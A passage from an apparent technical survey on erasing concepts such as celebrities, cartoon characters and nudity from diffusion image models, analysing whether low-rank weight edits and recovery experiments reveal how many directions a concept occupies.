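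A single person can also occupy a region of embedding space rather than a point. *ID-Cloak* (2025), a method for protecting photographs from being used to imitate someone, first learns one text embedding for a person. It then adjusts a copy of this embedding to fit each photograph and describes the copies with a normal distribution. The centre represents the person, and the spread represents differences in pose, expression and setting, not in identity. A method that erases the person still has to cover the whole region.

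Counting this kind of spread is possible in principle. Skierś and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions along which each shape varies in their toy model. Their estimates were correct for squares and triangles, but they found eight dimensions for circles instead of six. Estimates for real people can't be checked this way because the true number of dimensions is unknown.

Researchers have also used the weight-space method for concepts other than people. Dravid and colleagues applied it to 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car. *ImageGem* (2025) applied it to adapters made by users, where a direction represents one user's taste. These results suggest that the method is general, but they don't help determine how many dimensions identity has.

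### Named people and cartoon characters

Papers on erasure often test cartoon characters, whose results may not apply to real people. The main results on identity concern different kinds of subject:

| Study | Subjects | Can the original model draw them by name? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaintseva and colleagues, *SHIFT* | Snoopy | Yes | Steering along one direction per layer, or per block and token, greatly weakens the character |
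| Zaleska and colleagues | Barack Obama | Yes | Steering can make an unnamed US president look like Obama |
| Zhang and colleagues | More than 70 celebrities | Yes | A few layers account for most of the erasure |
| Dravid and colleagues | About 65,000 synthetic identities | No, each needs an adapter | Each identity is a point in weight space |

Snoopy has the same outline and colours in almost every picture. A real person's hair, age and expression change, and viewers may recognize the person from small details of the face. CLIP can also detect Snoopy easily, whereas testing for a person requires face recognition. A direction that erases Snoopy is therefore weak evidence that one direction would erase a celebrity. Cai and colleagues' choice of two prototypes per character is likewise not evidence about people. Some studies report different kinds of concept separately. *SuMa* (2025) does this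 for identities and artistic styles.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison between named people and artists. They took a model with a concept already erased, copied its 16 cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time, and measured how much each layer weakened the concept. They did this for more than 70 artistic styles, 70 objects and 70 celebrities.

| Measure | Artistic styles | Objects | Celebrities |
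|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect from the strongest layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
| Share from the five strongest layers | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Effective number of layers, out of 16 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

The last row applies the 1 / Σp² formula to the layers' shares. Erasing a celebrity depends mostly on one layer, while erasing a style involves most of the layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that styles are less compact than objects, but the difference between the two is small.

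These numbers are counts of layers, so they don't show how many directions a concept has. It could have one direction in each of 16 layers or 50 directions in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues also measured the groups differently, using CLIP scores for styles and objects but a face-recognition system for celebrities. Such a system may stop recognizing someone after a fairly small change to the face, so one layer could appear mostly responsible for a person's identity even if other layers also contain information about it.

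## What do low-rank weight edits show about a concept's dimension?

Stopping a model from drawing a concept can take far fewer directions than the concept occupies, so a successful low-rank edit doesn't show that the concept is low-dimensional. A weight edit with a single direction in each layer can weaken a cartoon character about as much as an edit with eight, but the character may still occupy several directions. In one experiment, edits that read randomly chosen directions erased celebrities and objects about as well as edits with carefully chosen ones.

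### Reading one direction and writing another

A layer with the weight matrix W turns an input x into the output Wx. A low-rank edit replaces W with W + BA, where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. At rank one, A is a single row, the read vector, and B is a single column, the write vector. The output becomes

Wx + (A·x)B.

The edit multiplies the write vector by the dot product A·x, adds the result to the output and does nothing else.

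Take A = (1, 2, 0) and B = (0, −1, 1):

| Row | W | BA | W + BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Second | 0, 3, 0 | −1, −2, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |

Every row of BA is a multiple of A, and every column is a multiple of B. The input (3, 1, 4) has a dot product of 5 with A, so the output changes from (10, 3, 7) to (10, −2, 12), a difference of 5 × (0, −1, 1). For the input (2, −1, 7), the dot product is 0, so the output stays at (11, −3, 9).

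An edit of rank r has r read vectors and r write vectors. Projecting out a direction u, which replaces W with W − Wuuᵀ, is a rank-one edit with u as the read vector and −Wu as the write vector. Training can find other pairs. The write vector doesn't have to cancel the layer's response to the read direction, so an edit can also work by detecting a concept and shifting the output in a different direction.

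Researchers usually train such edits with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W and adjusts only A and B. In a layer with 768 inputs and 320 outputs, W has 245,760 entries, while A and B together have 1,088 for a rank-one edit. The adapters that represent people as points in weight space are also low-rank edits.

### The one-dimensional adapter

The best-known evidence for rank one comes from SPM, introduced by Lyu, Yang and colleagues in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024). SPM adds a rank-one edit to the linear and convolutional layers of the U-Net, which makes the model only 0.05 percent larger. To erase "Mickey", training moves the model's noise prediction for that prompt to its prediction for an empty prompt and somewhat beyond, away from Mickey. A second training term, latent anchoring, penalizes changes to the predictions for other text embeddings, especially those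 least similar to the target.

When the model generates an image, a trigger multiplies each edit by the larger of two numbers: the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and for the target, and the share of the target's tokens that appear in the prompt. For example, "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with "Van Gogh", but it contains the full name, so the edit runs at full strength.

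The supplement to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* describes a test of SPM with one, two, four and eight directions per layer. Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 800 pictures per character. The third column of the table gives the share of Mickey pictures that CLIP matched to the empty prompt rather than to Mickey. The last two columns measure how much pictures of other characters differ from the original model's, so lower values mean less damage.

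| Directions per layer | CLIP score for Mickey | Not matched to Mickey | FID for Snoopy | FID for Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 71.9 | 2.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 63.0 | 13.5% | 31.3 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 15.3% | 32.1 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 62.7 | 14.9% | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 16.6% | 32.0 | 26.3 |

Using more directions made almost no difference to Mickey or the other characters. The share in the third column rises slightly, but the gap between one direction and eight is only 25 pictures out of 800, which could be chance. Lyu and colleagues conclude that one dimension is enough for erasure.

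However, CLIP still matched more than 80 percent of the pictures to Mickey at every size, so the erasure was mild by that measure. Lyu and colleagues argue from example pictures that the main figure no longer looks like Mickey, and that any further fall in the score would come from changes elsewhere in the picture, such as the background. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the target survives erasure with SPM. CLIP matched 98.3 percent of pictures to Snoopy before the edit and 77.5 percent after it. For Van Gogh's style, the rate fell only from 99.6 to 90.4 percent.

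The erasure was mild because of how the edit was trained and applied, not because it used too few directions. Without latent anchoring and the trigger, a one-dimensional edit lowered Mickey's CLIP score to 45.7 and raised the share of pictures not matched to Mickey to 78.9 percent. It also did more damage to Snoopy, whose FID rose from 31.3 to 103.5. In a separate test on erasing Snoopy, Lyu and colleagues raised the strength of the training target from 1 to 10. The share of pictures not matched to Snoopy rose from 20.1 to 41.4 percent, while Mickey's FID rose only from 28.4 to 29.8. Both changes had far more effect than going from one direction to eight. If additional directions help only when an erasure is strong, the size test could not have detected that benefit.

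SPM also uses the same rank for concepts of different breadth. Lyu and colleagues erased a single painting, *The Starry Night*, and compared the edited model's images with the original model's, using a network that detects copied images. Similarity fell to 0.09 for that painting but stayed at 0.84 and 0.87 for two other Van Gogh paintings. An edit of the same rank aimed at Van Gogh's whole style lowered the style's CLIP score from 74.0 to 51.8. If an edit's rank measured a concept's dimension, one painting would have as many dimensions as the painter's whole style.

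### Conflicting results for nudity

Tests of how well SPM removes nudity disagree widely. Lyu and colleagues counted 1,509 exposed body parts in the original model's I2P images and report that SPM removed 85.3 percent of them. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) used ImageGuard, a detector based on a multimodal language model, in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. On prompts from I2P, it detected nudity in 51 percent of images before SPM and 25 percent after. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, SPM left 608 of 612 detections, while steering along one direction per layer and step left 24.

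Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to the trigger, because I2P prompts often lead to nudity without mentioning it. The word "nudity" hardly ever appears in them, so the strength of the edit depends almost entirely on the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.2, for example, would reduce the edit to a fifth of its normal strength.

The trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues used it on the same benchmark. But for nudity they also trained for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000, tripled the strength of the training target, reduced the weight of latent anchoring to a tenth, and doubled the strength of the edit during generation. Wu and colleagues ran every competing method with its default settings, which may account for much of the gap. When Lyu and colleagues moved their nudity edit to models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, in one example it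 failed to clothe the figures until they doubled its strength.

The 608 remaining detections are poor evidence that nudity needs more than one direction, because an edit that the trigger keeps close to zero would fail at any rank.

### When higher rank erases less

Nudity is a more demanding test of rank than Mickey Mouse because it takes more varied forms. Kim and colleagues trained their edits on 1,000 pairs of images, each a nude picture and a copy in which an image-editing model had clothed the figure. They compared ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and found that more nudity remained at higher ranks, while the quality of ordinary images hardly changed. They chose rank 4 for their method, and at that rank ImageGuard found nudity in only 2.7 percent of images.

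Kim and colleagues suggest that a low rank acts as a bottleneck that makes the model learn the main erasure direction without overfitting to the retained concepts. This is a plausible claim about training. A rank-32 edit can do everything a rank-4 edit can, since training could leave the other 28 directions at zero. If the higher rank gives a worse result, training failed to find an available solution, and the result doesn't show how many directions nudity occupies.

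The test also leaves out ranks one to three. In Liao and colleagues' CleanVideo experiment, nudity in videos became much rarer as the number of directions per module rose from one to four. The two results are compatible because their ranges overlap only at four. But the models and training methods differ too much to conclude that four is the right number for nudity.

Even the label "rank 4" needs care here. Kim and colleagues build on DoRA, a variant of LoRA that describes each column of the weight matrix by a length and a direction. The low-rank edit changes the directions, and training adjusts the lengths separately. Changing the lengths can alter every column at once. For example, rescaling the columns of a 3 × 3 identity matrix by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 changes the matrix by

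(0.1, 0, 0), (0, −0.1, 0), (0, 0, 0.2),

which has rank three. The complete weight change can therefore have full rank, even when the low-rank part has only four directions.

A higher rank also changes the starting point of training. The method splits each original weight matrix into a frozen part and a trainable part of rank r, choosing the trainable part based on the weights' sensitivity to the nude and clothed images. Training can therefore change more of the original weights at rank 32 than at rank 4, which alone could make it less stable.

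For the same concept, nudity, whether a rank limit helped depended on the training target. When Kim and colleagues trained the model to treat nudity like an empty prompt, ordinary LoRA left nudity in 12 percent of images, compared with 8 percent for training without a rank limit. When they trained on the pairs of nude and clothed images, LoRA did better, leaving nudity in 4.3 percent of images, compared with 6.7 percent without the limit.

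### One edit for thirty celebrities

In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) erased 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and pornographic content from a single model. They grouped the targets under broader concepts, such as "bird" for jays and macaws, and trained one edit per group to the cross-attention keys and values. All 30 celebrities shared the edit for "person".

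Erasing many celebrities can ruin the model's pictures of people in general. To prevent this, Tu and colleagues apply SVD to the text embeddings of descriptions of the broader concept, "person", to find their main directions. They choose read vectors perpendicular to those directions, freeze them, and train only the write vectors. If an embedding lies entirely within the main directions of "person", its dot product with every read vector is zero, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

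They tested five ranks:

| Rank | Share of the matrix kept | Erased concepts still recognized | CLIP score for the broader concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.79% | 5.8% | 25.43 |
| 3 | 98.01% | 5.7% | 26.10 |
| 5 | 98.53% | 5.8% | 26.21 |
| 7 | 98.75% | 6.7% | 26.18 |
| 9 | 98.85% | 6.7% | 26.20 |

The percentages in the second column measure how well r read vectors can approximate the directions perpendicular to the broader concept that the edit should preserve. They don't measure the dimension of the erased concept, so they don't show that a celebrity, for example, is 90 percent one-dimensional. The text embedding has more than 700 perpendicular directions, and if the matrix weighted them equally, one read vector would account for only about 0.1 percent. The reported percentages are far higher, so the matrix must weight a few directions much more heavily than the rest.

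The third column is more relevant to erasure, and it shows no benefit from a higher rank. At rank one, each edited matrix has a single read vector for all 30 celebrities. Their faces are very unlikely to all lie along one line, since reproducing even one particular person takes many dimensions in weight space. A higher rank probably doesn't help because the edit is trained to weaken the attention between the tokens of a celebrity's name and the part of the image where that person appears. To do that, it has to detect that the prompt contains one of the names, but it doesn't have to represent what any of the 30 people look like.

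Another comparison in the same study casts doubt on whether read vectors show where a concept lies. Tu and colleagues replaced their chosen read vectors with random ones, froze those, and again trained only the write vectors. Classifiers still recognized 5.4 percent of the erased celebrities, the same as with the chosen vectors, and 2.2 percent of the erased objects, compared with 2.1 percent. The choice mattered slightly more for the celebrities that the model should retain, whom a classifier recognized in 83.4 percent of pictures with the chosen vectors and 81.1 percent with the random ones.

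Random read vectors can work because almost every embedding has some component along a random direction. The dot product may be small, but training can compensate by lengthening the write vector. An edit may therefore erase a concept even if the directions it reads have no special connection to that concept.

### Sliders for single attributes

Researchers also use low-rank edits to adjust attributes. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train one edit for each attribute, such as age, and multiply it by an adjustable number:

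W + αBA.

A positive α might make a person older and a negative one younger. The training target is the model's usual prediction plus a multiple of the difference between its predictions for two opposite prompts, such as "old person" and "young person". To keep age separate from race, the method sums these differences over people of several races. Users can combine as many as 50 sliders in one picture.

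A slider has one setting, but its edit usually has more than one direction. *CASL* (2026) uses Concept Sliders as a baseline, following the original implementation, and gives the rank as four. Moving the slider changes the strength of all four directions in each layer together, so the weights move along a straight line.

Gandikota and colleagues write that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace". As evidence, they compare age sliders trained with and without a rank limit. The limited slider changed age more (a CLIP gain of 3.93 compared with 3.18) and the rest of the picture less (an LPIPS distance of 0.06 compared with 0.23). Unwanted changes of race or gender were also about half as common. This shows that a rank limit makes sliders more precise. But training can't find the minimum rank when researchers set the rank in advance. They would have to lower it until the slider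 stopped working.

The later SliderSpace method, which trains one slider per principal component of the pictures' CLIP vectors, does use rank one. By default, it makes 40 sliders for each prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found coverage and variety improved up to about 40 sliders and then levelled off. For artistic styles, ten sliders did as well as 64 Concept Sliders based on styles a language model suggested.

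They also found that rank-one sliders outperformed higher-rank ones with the same training budget. Like Kim and colleagues' test, this favours low rank as a way to train. Each slider is also designed to target a single direction, so rank one is unsurprisingly enough. The 40 directions for the whole prompt describe variation among its pictures, such as differences between people, not whether a person is present.

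SliderSpace's principal components give some evidence about a concept's breadth that doesn't depend on training sliders. The 50th component for "person" has about as much variation as the 20th for "waterfalls", so pictures of people vary in more ways. Some of this variation isn't specific to people. When SliderSpace used a face-recognition network instead of CLIP, the sliders for "person" controlled attributes such as age and also worked on pictures of dogs.

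### From the edit to the concept

An edit that has rank one in each layer can depend on many directions across layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers take the same 768-dimensional text embeddings as input. A rank-one edit to one of these 32 matrices depends on a single direction in the embedding space, given by its read vector, so edits to all 32 can depend on up to 32 dimensions together. SPM also edits other layers. Applying SVD to the 32 read vectors would show how many directions the edits use together. If the vectors are nearly parallel, the combined edit is close to one-dimensional in the text embedding. Otherwise, "one-dimensional" describes only the edits to individual layers.

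An edit can also suppress a concept without covering every direction the concept occupies, because disrupting one part of a computation may be enough to stop the result. Suppose a model draws a nude figure when two activations, s and t, add up to more than 3, and a typical prompt sets each to 2. An edit that sets s to zero reduces the total to 2, so the nudity disappears even though t is unchanged. A prompt that raises t to 4 brings the nudity back.

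Kim and colleagues' results suggest that real models have several points where an edit can block a concept. Nudity remained in 2.7 percent of images when they edited only the cross-attention layers and in 2.0 percent when they edited only the other layers, although ordinary images were worse with the second edit. The two sets of layers share no weights, so each edit stopped nearly all the nudity without changing the layers used by the other. The rank of either edit therefore shows how many directions were enough to block nudity in the edited layers, but the concept may occupy more directions there and elsewhere.

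### What a sound test would need

A sweep over ranks could still provide good evidence if its design separated the effect of the concept from the effect of the training. It should compare a broad concept, such as nudity or violence, with a narrow one, such as Mickey Mouse. If the broad concept occupies more directions, additional rank should improve its edit more. Each edit should apply to a single site, so that the ranks of different layers don't add up, and should have no trigger that depends on the prompt.

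The prompts need to vary as much as the concept does. A test on nudity could train the edit on prompts for photographs, oil paintings, sculptures and ink drawings, with both direct and indirect wording. It could then measure erasure separately for each kind using new prompts, because an average could hide a failure on a rare kind.

Researchers should train edits of every rank with the same budget, large enough that none is still improving when training ends. They should tune the learning rate separately for each rank, because standard LoRA software divides the edit by its rank, which makes high-rank edits weaker at the same settings. They should then compare edits that do equal damage to retained concepts.

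Applying SVD to the finished edits would also show how many directions they use. An edit that could use eight directions but puts 99 percent of its squared length into one has an effective rank of one. Edits with frozen random read vectors would show how much of the erasure depends on reading the right directions.

If, under these conditions, rank-one edits erased nude photographs but not nude ink drawings, and rank-four edits erased both with no more damage, that would be good evidence that erasing nudity at that site takes more than one direction. If rank-one edits did equally well on every kind of prompt, that would show that one direction is enough to block nudity there, although the model might still represent nudity in several.

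## What is left of a concept after one direction is removed?

An edit that stops a model from drawing a celebrity by name usually leaves other inputs that still produce the same face. In one set of experiments, these inputs overlapped only weakly with the one the edit had targeted. Erasing two of them together had little lasting effect, while erasing three almost eliminated the concept. This suggests that a concept occupies several directions, but a single, poorly estimated direction could produce similar results, as could knowledge in parts of the model that the edit didn't change.

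### Learning an erased concept again

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham searched for such inputs with textual inversion. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to learn made-up words, or tokens, from pictures of five concepts. From the later part of each training run, they kept a series of tokens that all produced the concept. They then erased one token from the series with Concept Ablation, which trains a model to treat a specific term, such as "grumpy cat", like a more general one, such as "cat". The other tokens, whose cosine similarity with the erased one ranged from 0.6 to 1, also stopped producing the concept.

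A new token trained on the edited model produced the concept again, although its cosine similarity with the earlier tokens was only 0.3 to 0.4, an angle of about 70 degrees. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero, so the new token still partly overlapped with the earlier ones. In the paper's main experiments, every search for a token starts from the same ordinary word, which may account for some of this overlap.

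Nguyen, Tran and Pham repeatedly erased and relearned a concept, collecting one token per round. To measure how well the early tokens covered the later ones, they projected each later token onto the span of the first few and took the cosine between the token and its projection. The average cosine exceeded 0.6 when the span included three or more tokens. They then tested STEREO, a method that erases a set of tokens together. A newly learned token still recovered the concept in 85.3 percent of images after STEREO erased the first two tokens, but in only 3.2 percent after it erased the first three. They conclude that a concept is a subspace, and that it takes at least three rounds to collect tokens that span it.

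The drop from 85 to 3 percent is the most persuasive result, because the erasure method stayed the same and only one token was added. The threshold of 0.6 has less support. Tokens from a single training run already resemble each other, and no token in the first test had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. At a cosine of 0.6, only 36 percent of a token's squared length lies in the span, and the other 64 percent could be irrelevant variation or more of the concept.

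### Mapping one subspace onto another

STEREO removes concepts thoroughly but makes ordinary images much worse. *SuMa* moves the concept's subspace onto that of a similar, harmless concept, which is intended to give a similar erasure with less damage.

In each round, the method keeps two tokens from the same training run. The final token produces images of the target, such as Grumpy Cat, while an early one produces images of something more general, such as an ordinary cat. Both go through the text encoder and then through the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer. In each layer, the vectors from the final tokens span the target subspace, and those from the early tokens span the reference subspace.

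Training then changes the key and value matrices until the target vectors lie in the reference subspace. Suppose that subspace contains all vectors of the form (a, b, 0), and a target token produces (3, 1, 4). Its projection is (3, 1, 0), so the penalty, which is the squared distance between the two, is 4² = 16. A second penalty keeps the reference vectors where they are. A third loss, from Concept Ablation, makes the model's noise prediction for the target match the original model's prediction for the general term.

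Early tokens make good references because they are close to the target, so the weights need to change less. For the robot R2-D2, the early token is 0.64 from the final one, while the ordinary text embedding is 1.23 away. But a reference that is too close to the target fails. When Nguyen, Tran and Pham took the early token from step 70 of training instead of step 50, recovery of erased celebrities rose from 9 to 67 percent.

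Tests of the method covered three celebrities (David Beckham, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert) and three characters (Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 and Grumpy Cat). The table shows how often a newly learned token recovered the concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the FID for everyday scenes.

| Method | Celebrities recovered | FID | Characters recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91% | 17.0 | 97% | 17.0 |
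| Concept Ablation | 87% | 18.2 | 97% | 18.4 |
| MACE | 89% | 16.7 | 97% | 16.9 |
| STEREO | 2% | 26.3 | 3% | 27.0 |
| SuMa | 9% | 17.9 | 17% | 22.3 |

After a model is edited with Concept Ablation or MACE, prompts that name the celebrity or character produce the target in at most 5 percent of images. A new token still recovers the target about as often as in the unedited model. The usual test only checks whether the name still works, so passing it doesn't show that the model can no longer draw the target.

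Moving the subspace is not enough by itself. Without the term from Concept Ablation, a new token recovered the three celebrities in 57 to 73 percent of images, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the full method. For the characters, the rates were 38 to 47 percent without the term and 14 to 19 percent for the full method. If the three collected directions contained everything the model could use to draw a celebrity, moving them should have worked much better.

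The results also apply only to narrow concepts. For nudity, even the early tokens produce nude figures, so they can't serve as a harmless reference. Nguyen, Tran and Pham recommend combining their method with another one to remove nudity. Three rounds is therefore not an estimate of how many directions nudity occupies.

### Steering around a concept or destroying it

After a concept is erased, a diffusion model may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only have stopped responding to the words for it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Destruction makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input, while avoidance changes how the prompt guides the image and may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

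To distinguish them, Lu and colleagues used four kinds of test. They searched for new inputs that produce the concept, gave the model part of a picture as context, added noise while it generated an image, and traced what it generated as the erasure became stronger. They applied these tests to ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with seven erasure methods.

Three of the seven methods appeared earlier: UCE, RECE and STEREO. Two more are versions of ESD, which trains the model to steer away from a concept. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes other layers of the U-Net. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

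The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept, with the last column for concepts that the model should retain.

| Method | Concept named | New token | Unfinished image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
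| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

In the unfinished-image test, the original model performs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model performs the rest. Models edited with UCE, RECE or either version of ESD often complete the erased concept, which is consistent with avoiding the concept rather than losing it. Models edited with gradient ascent hardly ever complete it, as expected if the concept was destroyed. But gradient ascent also damages many unrelated concepts, so this result may reflect general damage to the model.

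STEREO is hard to classify because it resists new tokens about as well as the task-vector method but completes unfinished images more than three times as often. Erasing the tokens that span a concept in the text evidently doesn't prevent the model from recognizing the concept in an unfinished image. However, some of the information needed to complete the image is already in it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes a similar one, notes that a latent made from a picture of the concept preserves information about it.

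Two other tests can also overstate how much of a concept remains. When Lu and colleagues had models fill a hole in a picture of the concept, a classifier recognized the concept in 62 to 69 percent of results after every kind of erasure, but it was given the part of the picture around the hole as well. Inside the hole, the CLIP score fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to between 22.7 and 26.9 after erasure. The added-noise figures come from the most concept-like of 24 images per prompt, so they overstate how often the concept appears in a typical image.

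In the tracing test, the models edited by gradient ascent and task vectors produced one consistent substitute for the missing concept, while the ESD models produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues interpret a consistent substitute as a sign that the concept was destroyed, because the prompt still guides the model towards the concept and the model generates the nearest thing it can. They add that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

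No single test measures how much of a concept remains. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, applied four recovery tests to models from which nudity had been erased. For CURE, which removes several text directions, the recovery rate ranged from 32 to 98 percent depending on the test. The ranking of methods can also change with the test.

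### Four explanations for what remains

Sometimes a concept survives for the trivial reason that the edit doesn't act on the prompt, as when an edit aimed at Van Gogh's name doesn't affect the words "starry night". When the edit does act on the prompt, four explanations could account for what remains. Each predicts a different result when researchers remove the best single direction they can find and then remove more at the same site.

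| Explanation | After the best single direction | After more directions at the same site | Classifiers at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| More directions at the site | Some forms of the concept still appear | The concept disappears after a few | A linear classifier still succeeds on some kinds of prompt |
| A badly estimated first direction | The concept disappears | No further change | A linear classifier fails |
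| Nonlinear encoding | The concept still appears | Little change until many are gone | Only a nonlinear classifier succeeds |
| Another route through the model | The concept still appears | No change | Every classifier fails |

Several explanations can be true together. A concept with many values, such as artistic style, also needs up to k − 1 directions for k values, so the table is most useful for concepts that are either present or absent.

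A badly estimated direction can make a concept that occupies one direction appear to occupy several. Suppose a concept lies entirely along (1, 0, 0), and two tokens for it are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The tokens contain the same amount of the concept, but their cosine is only 0.36, which is within the range that *SuMa* reports. Projecting out the first token reduces the concept component of the second only from 0.6 to 0.384, so 64 percent of it remains. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) removes the concept from both tokens.

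In word embeddings, INLP, which removes one classifier direction after another, needed 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender from linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) did it in one step by projecting out the difference between the class means. A classifier's direction can depend mostly on the few words near the boundary between the classes, while the mean difference uses all the words.

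The estimate also depends on where in the model the directions are found. Moon and colleagues used the same six prompts per concept to find directions in the text embedding and in the cross-attention output, then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on new, more varied prompts. The classifier trained on the cross-attention directions recognized the concept about five times as often.

That comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the site from the effect of the number of directions. Moon and colleagues kept enough directions at each site to explain the same share of the variation, which may take far more directions at one site than at the other. Cross-attention outputs change with the starting noise and the denoising step, so with the method's standard settings, six prompts give 600 vectors per layer. The team's tests on SDXL and FLUX are more informative. Raising the share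 of variation explained adds directions, but over much of the range it hardly improved the edits based on text embeddings. Edits based on cross-attention outputs suppressed cartoon characters much better, so adding directions from the text embeddings didn't make up for using the worse site.

Language models often encode concepts nonlinearly. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues hid gender from linear classifiers, a nonlinear classifier still identified it with 82 percent accuracy. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), nonlinear classifiers were over 99 percent accurate after linear erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that brings nonlinear classifiers close to chance in some settings, and the number of directions removed controls the strength of the erasure. These results don't show that an image generator uses the information a nonlinear classifier can detect. Testing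 that would require removing the information and checking whether the images change.

An erased concept could also return through layers that the edit didn't change or through the image latent. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that erased models can still produce pictures of the concept from likely starting latents, and that many different latents lead to the same picture. These latents come from existing pictures, so here too the input carries information about the concept.

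In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the layers more directly. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods, five of which changed only cross-attention. They then added a fixed direction, taken from the original model, to the edited model's activations. Across 67 combinations of method and concept, a mean-difference direction brought the concept back in an average of 20 percent of images, and a direction built from selected features did so in 40 percent. Random directions of the same size did so in 2 percent. The later layers of these models can therefore still turn a suitable activation into a picture of the concept.

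However, the added direction contains information from the original model, and Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much knowledge the edited model retains. Their detectors also sometimes responded to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. People judged a sample of images from a model with cats erased and accepted 10 of 20 as showing a cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for random directions.

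### What *SuMa*'s result can exclude

The experiments with learned tokens show that no single token represents the whole concept. They also show that the image latent can't be the only remaining route, because the concept returned when the text input changed. The other explanations are harder to rule out.

One of the tests addresses whether a concept survives because the removed direction was badly estimated. Nguyen, Tran and Pham computed a single token whose keys and values were as close as possible to those of the three tokens they had collected. Erasing it with Concept Ablation erased all three, but newly learned tokens still recovered the concept, so a better-centred token was not enough to remove it.

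Suppose that a concept has a single direction, and that each new token contains the same 0.6 of the concept plus an unrelated part of its own. Projecting out two tokens leaves 47 percent of the concept component in a new token, and projecting out three leaves 37 percent. Projecting out the average of the three also leaves 37 percent. So if the concept had one direction, projecting out the central token should have worked as well as projecting out all three, but it did not work as well.

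The overlap between tokens also suggests that the concept occupies a subspace with few dimensions. If every pair of tokens had a cosine of 0.4 because of one shared component, the cosine between a fourth token and the span of the first three would be only 0.52. The observed average was above 0.6, so later tokens seem to share components that were specific to individual earlier ones. Alternatively, the later tokens may contain less of the concept and more of their common starting word.

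Both arguments treat erasure as projection, but these methods train the model's weights. The comparison also isn't fair, because STEREO erased the set of three tokens while Concept Ablation erased the central one. STEREO is also the stronger method, as its much higher FID shows, and this could explain some of the difference. Bad estimation therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for these concepts, but a fair comparison would have to erase the central token with STEREO.

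The cosines compare tokens before they enter the text encoder. The encoder is a nonlinear network and could map two tokens at an angle of 70 degrees to nearly parallel vectors. The concept might then have several directions among the tokens but only one in the cross-attention output.

For celebrities, there is evidence that some of the knowledge lies beyond the edited weights. When the method only moved the subspace, without the term from Concept Ablation, the new token produced the celebrity in the edited model but not in the original one. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and later layers draw a certain person if the first number exceeds 2. The input (3, 0) then produces the person. If an edit makes the layer swap the two numbers, (3, 0) no longer produces the person but (0, 3) does, although it didn't in the original model. The edit leaves the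 knowledge in the later layers intact and changes only which input reaches it.

A token of this kind is not a further direction of the original concept. Nguyen, Tran and Pham saw the effect only for celebrities. In the rounds with Concept Ablation, though, the tokens from the first four rounds also produced their concepts in unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. So the original model responds to several weakly overlapping inputs for the same concept, as expected if the concept has further directions at the text input.

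### Removing directions one at a time

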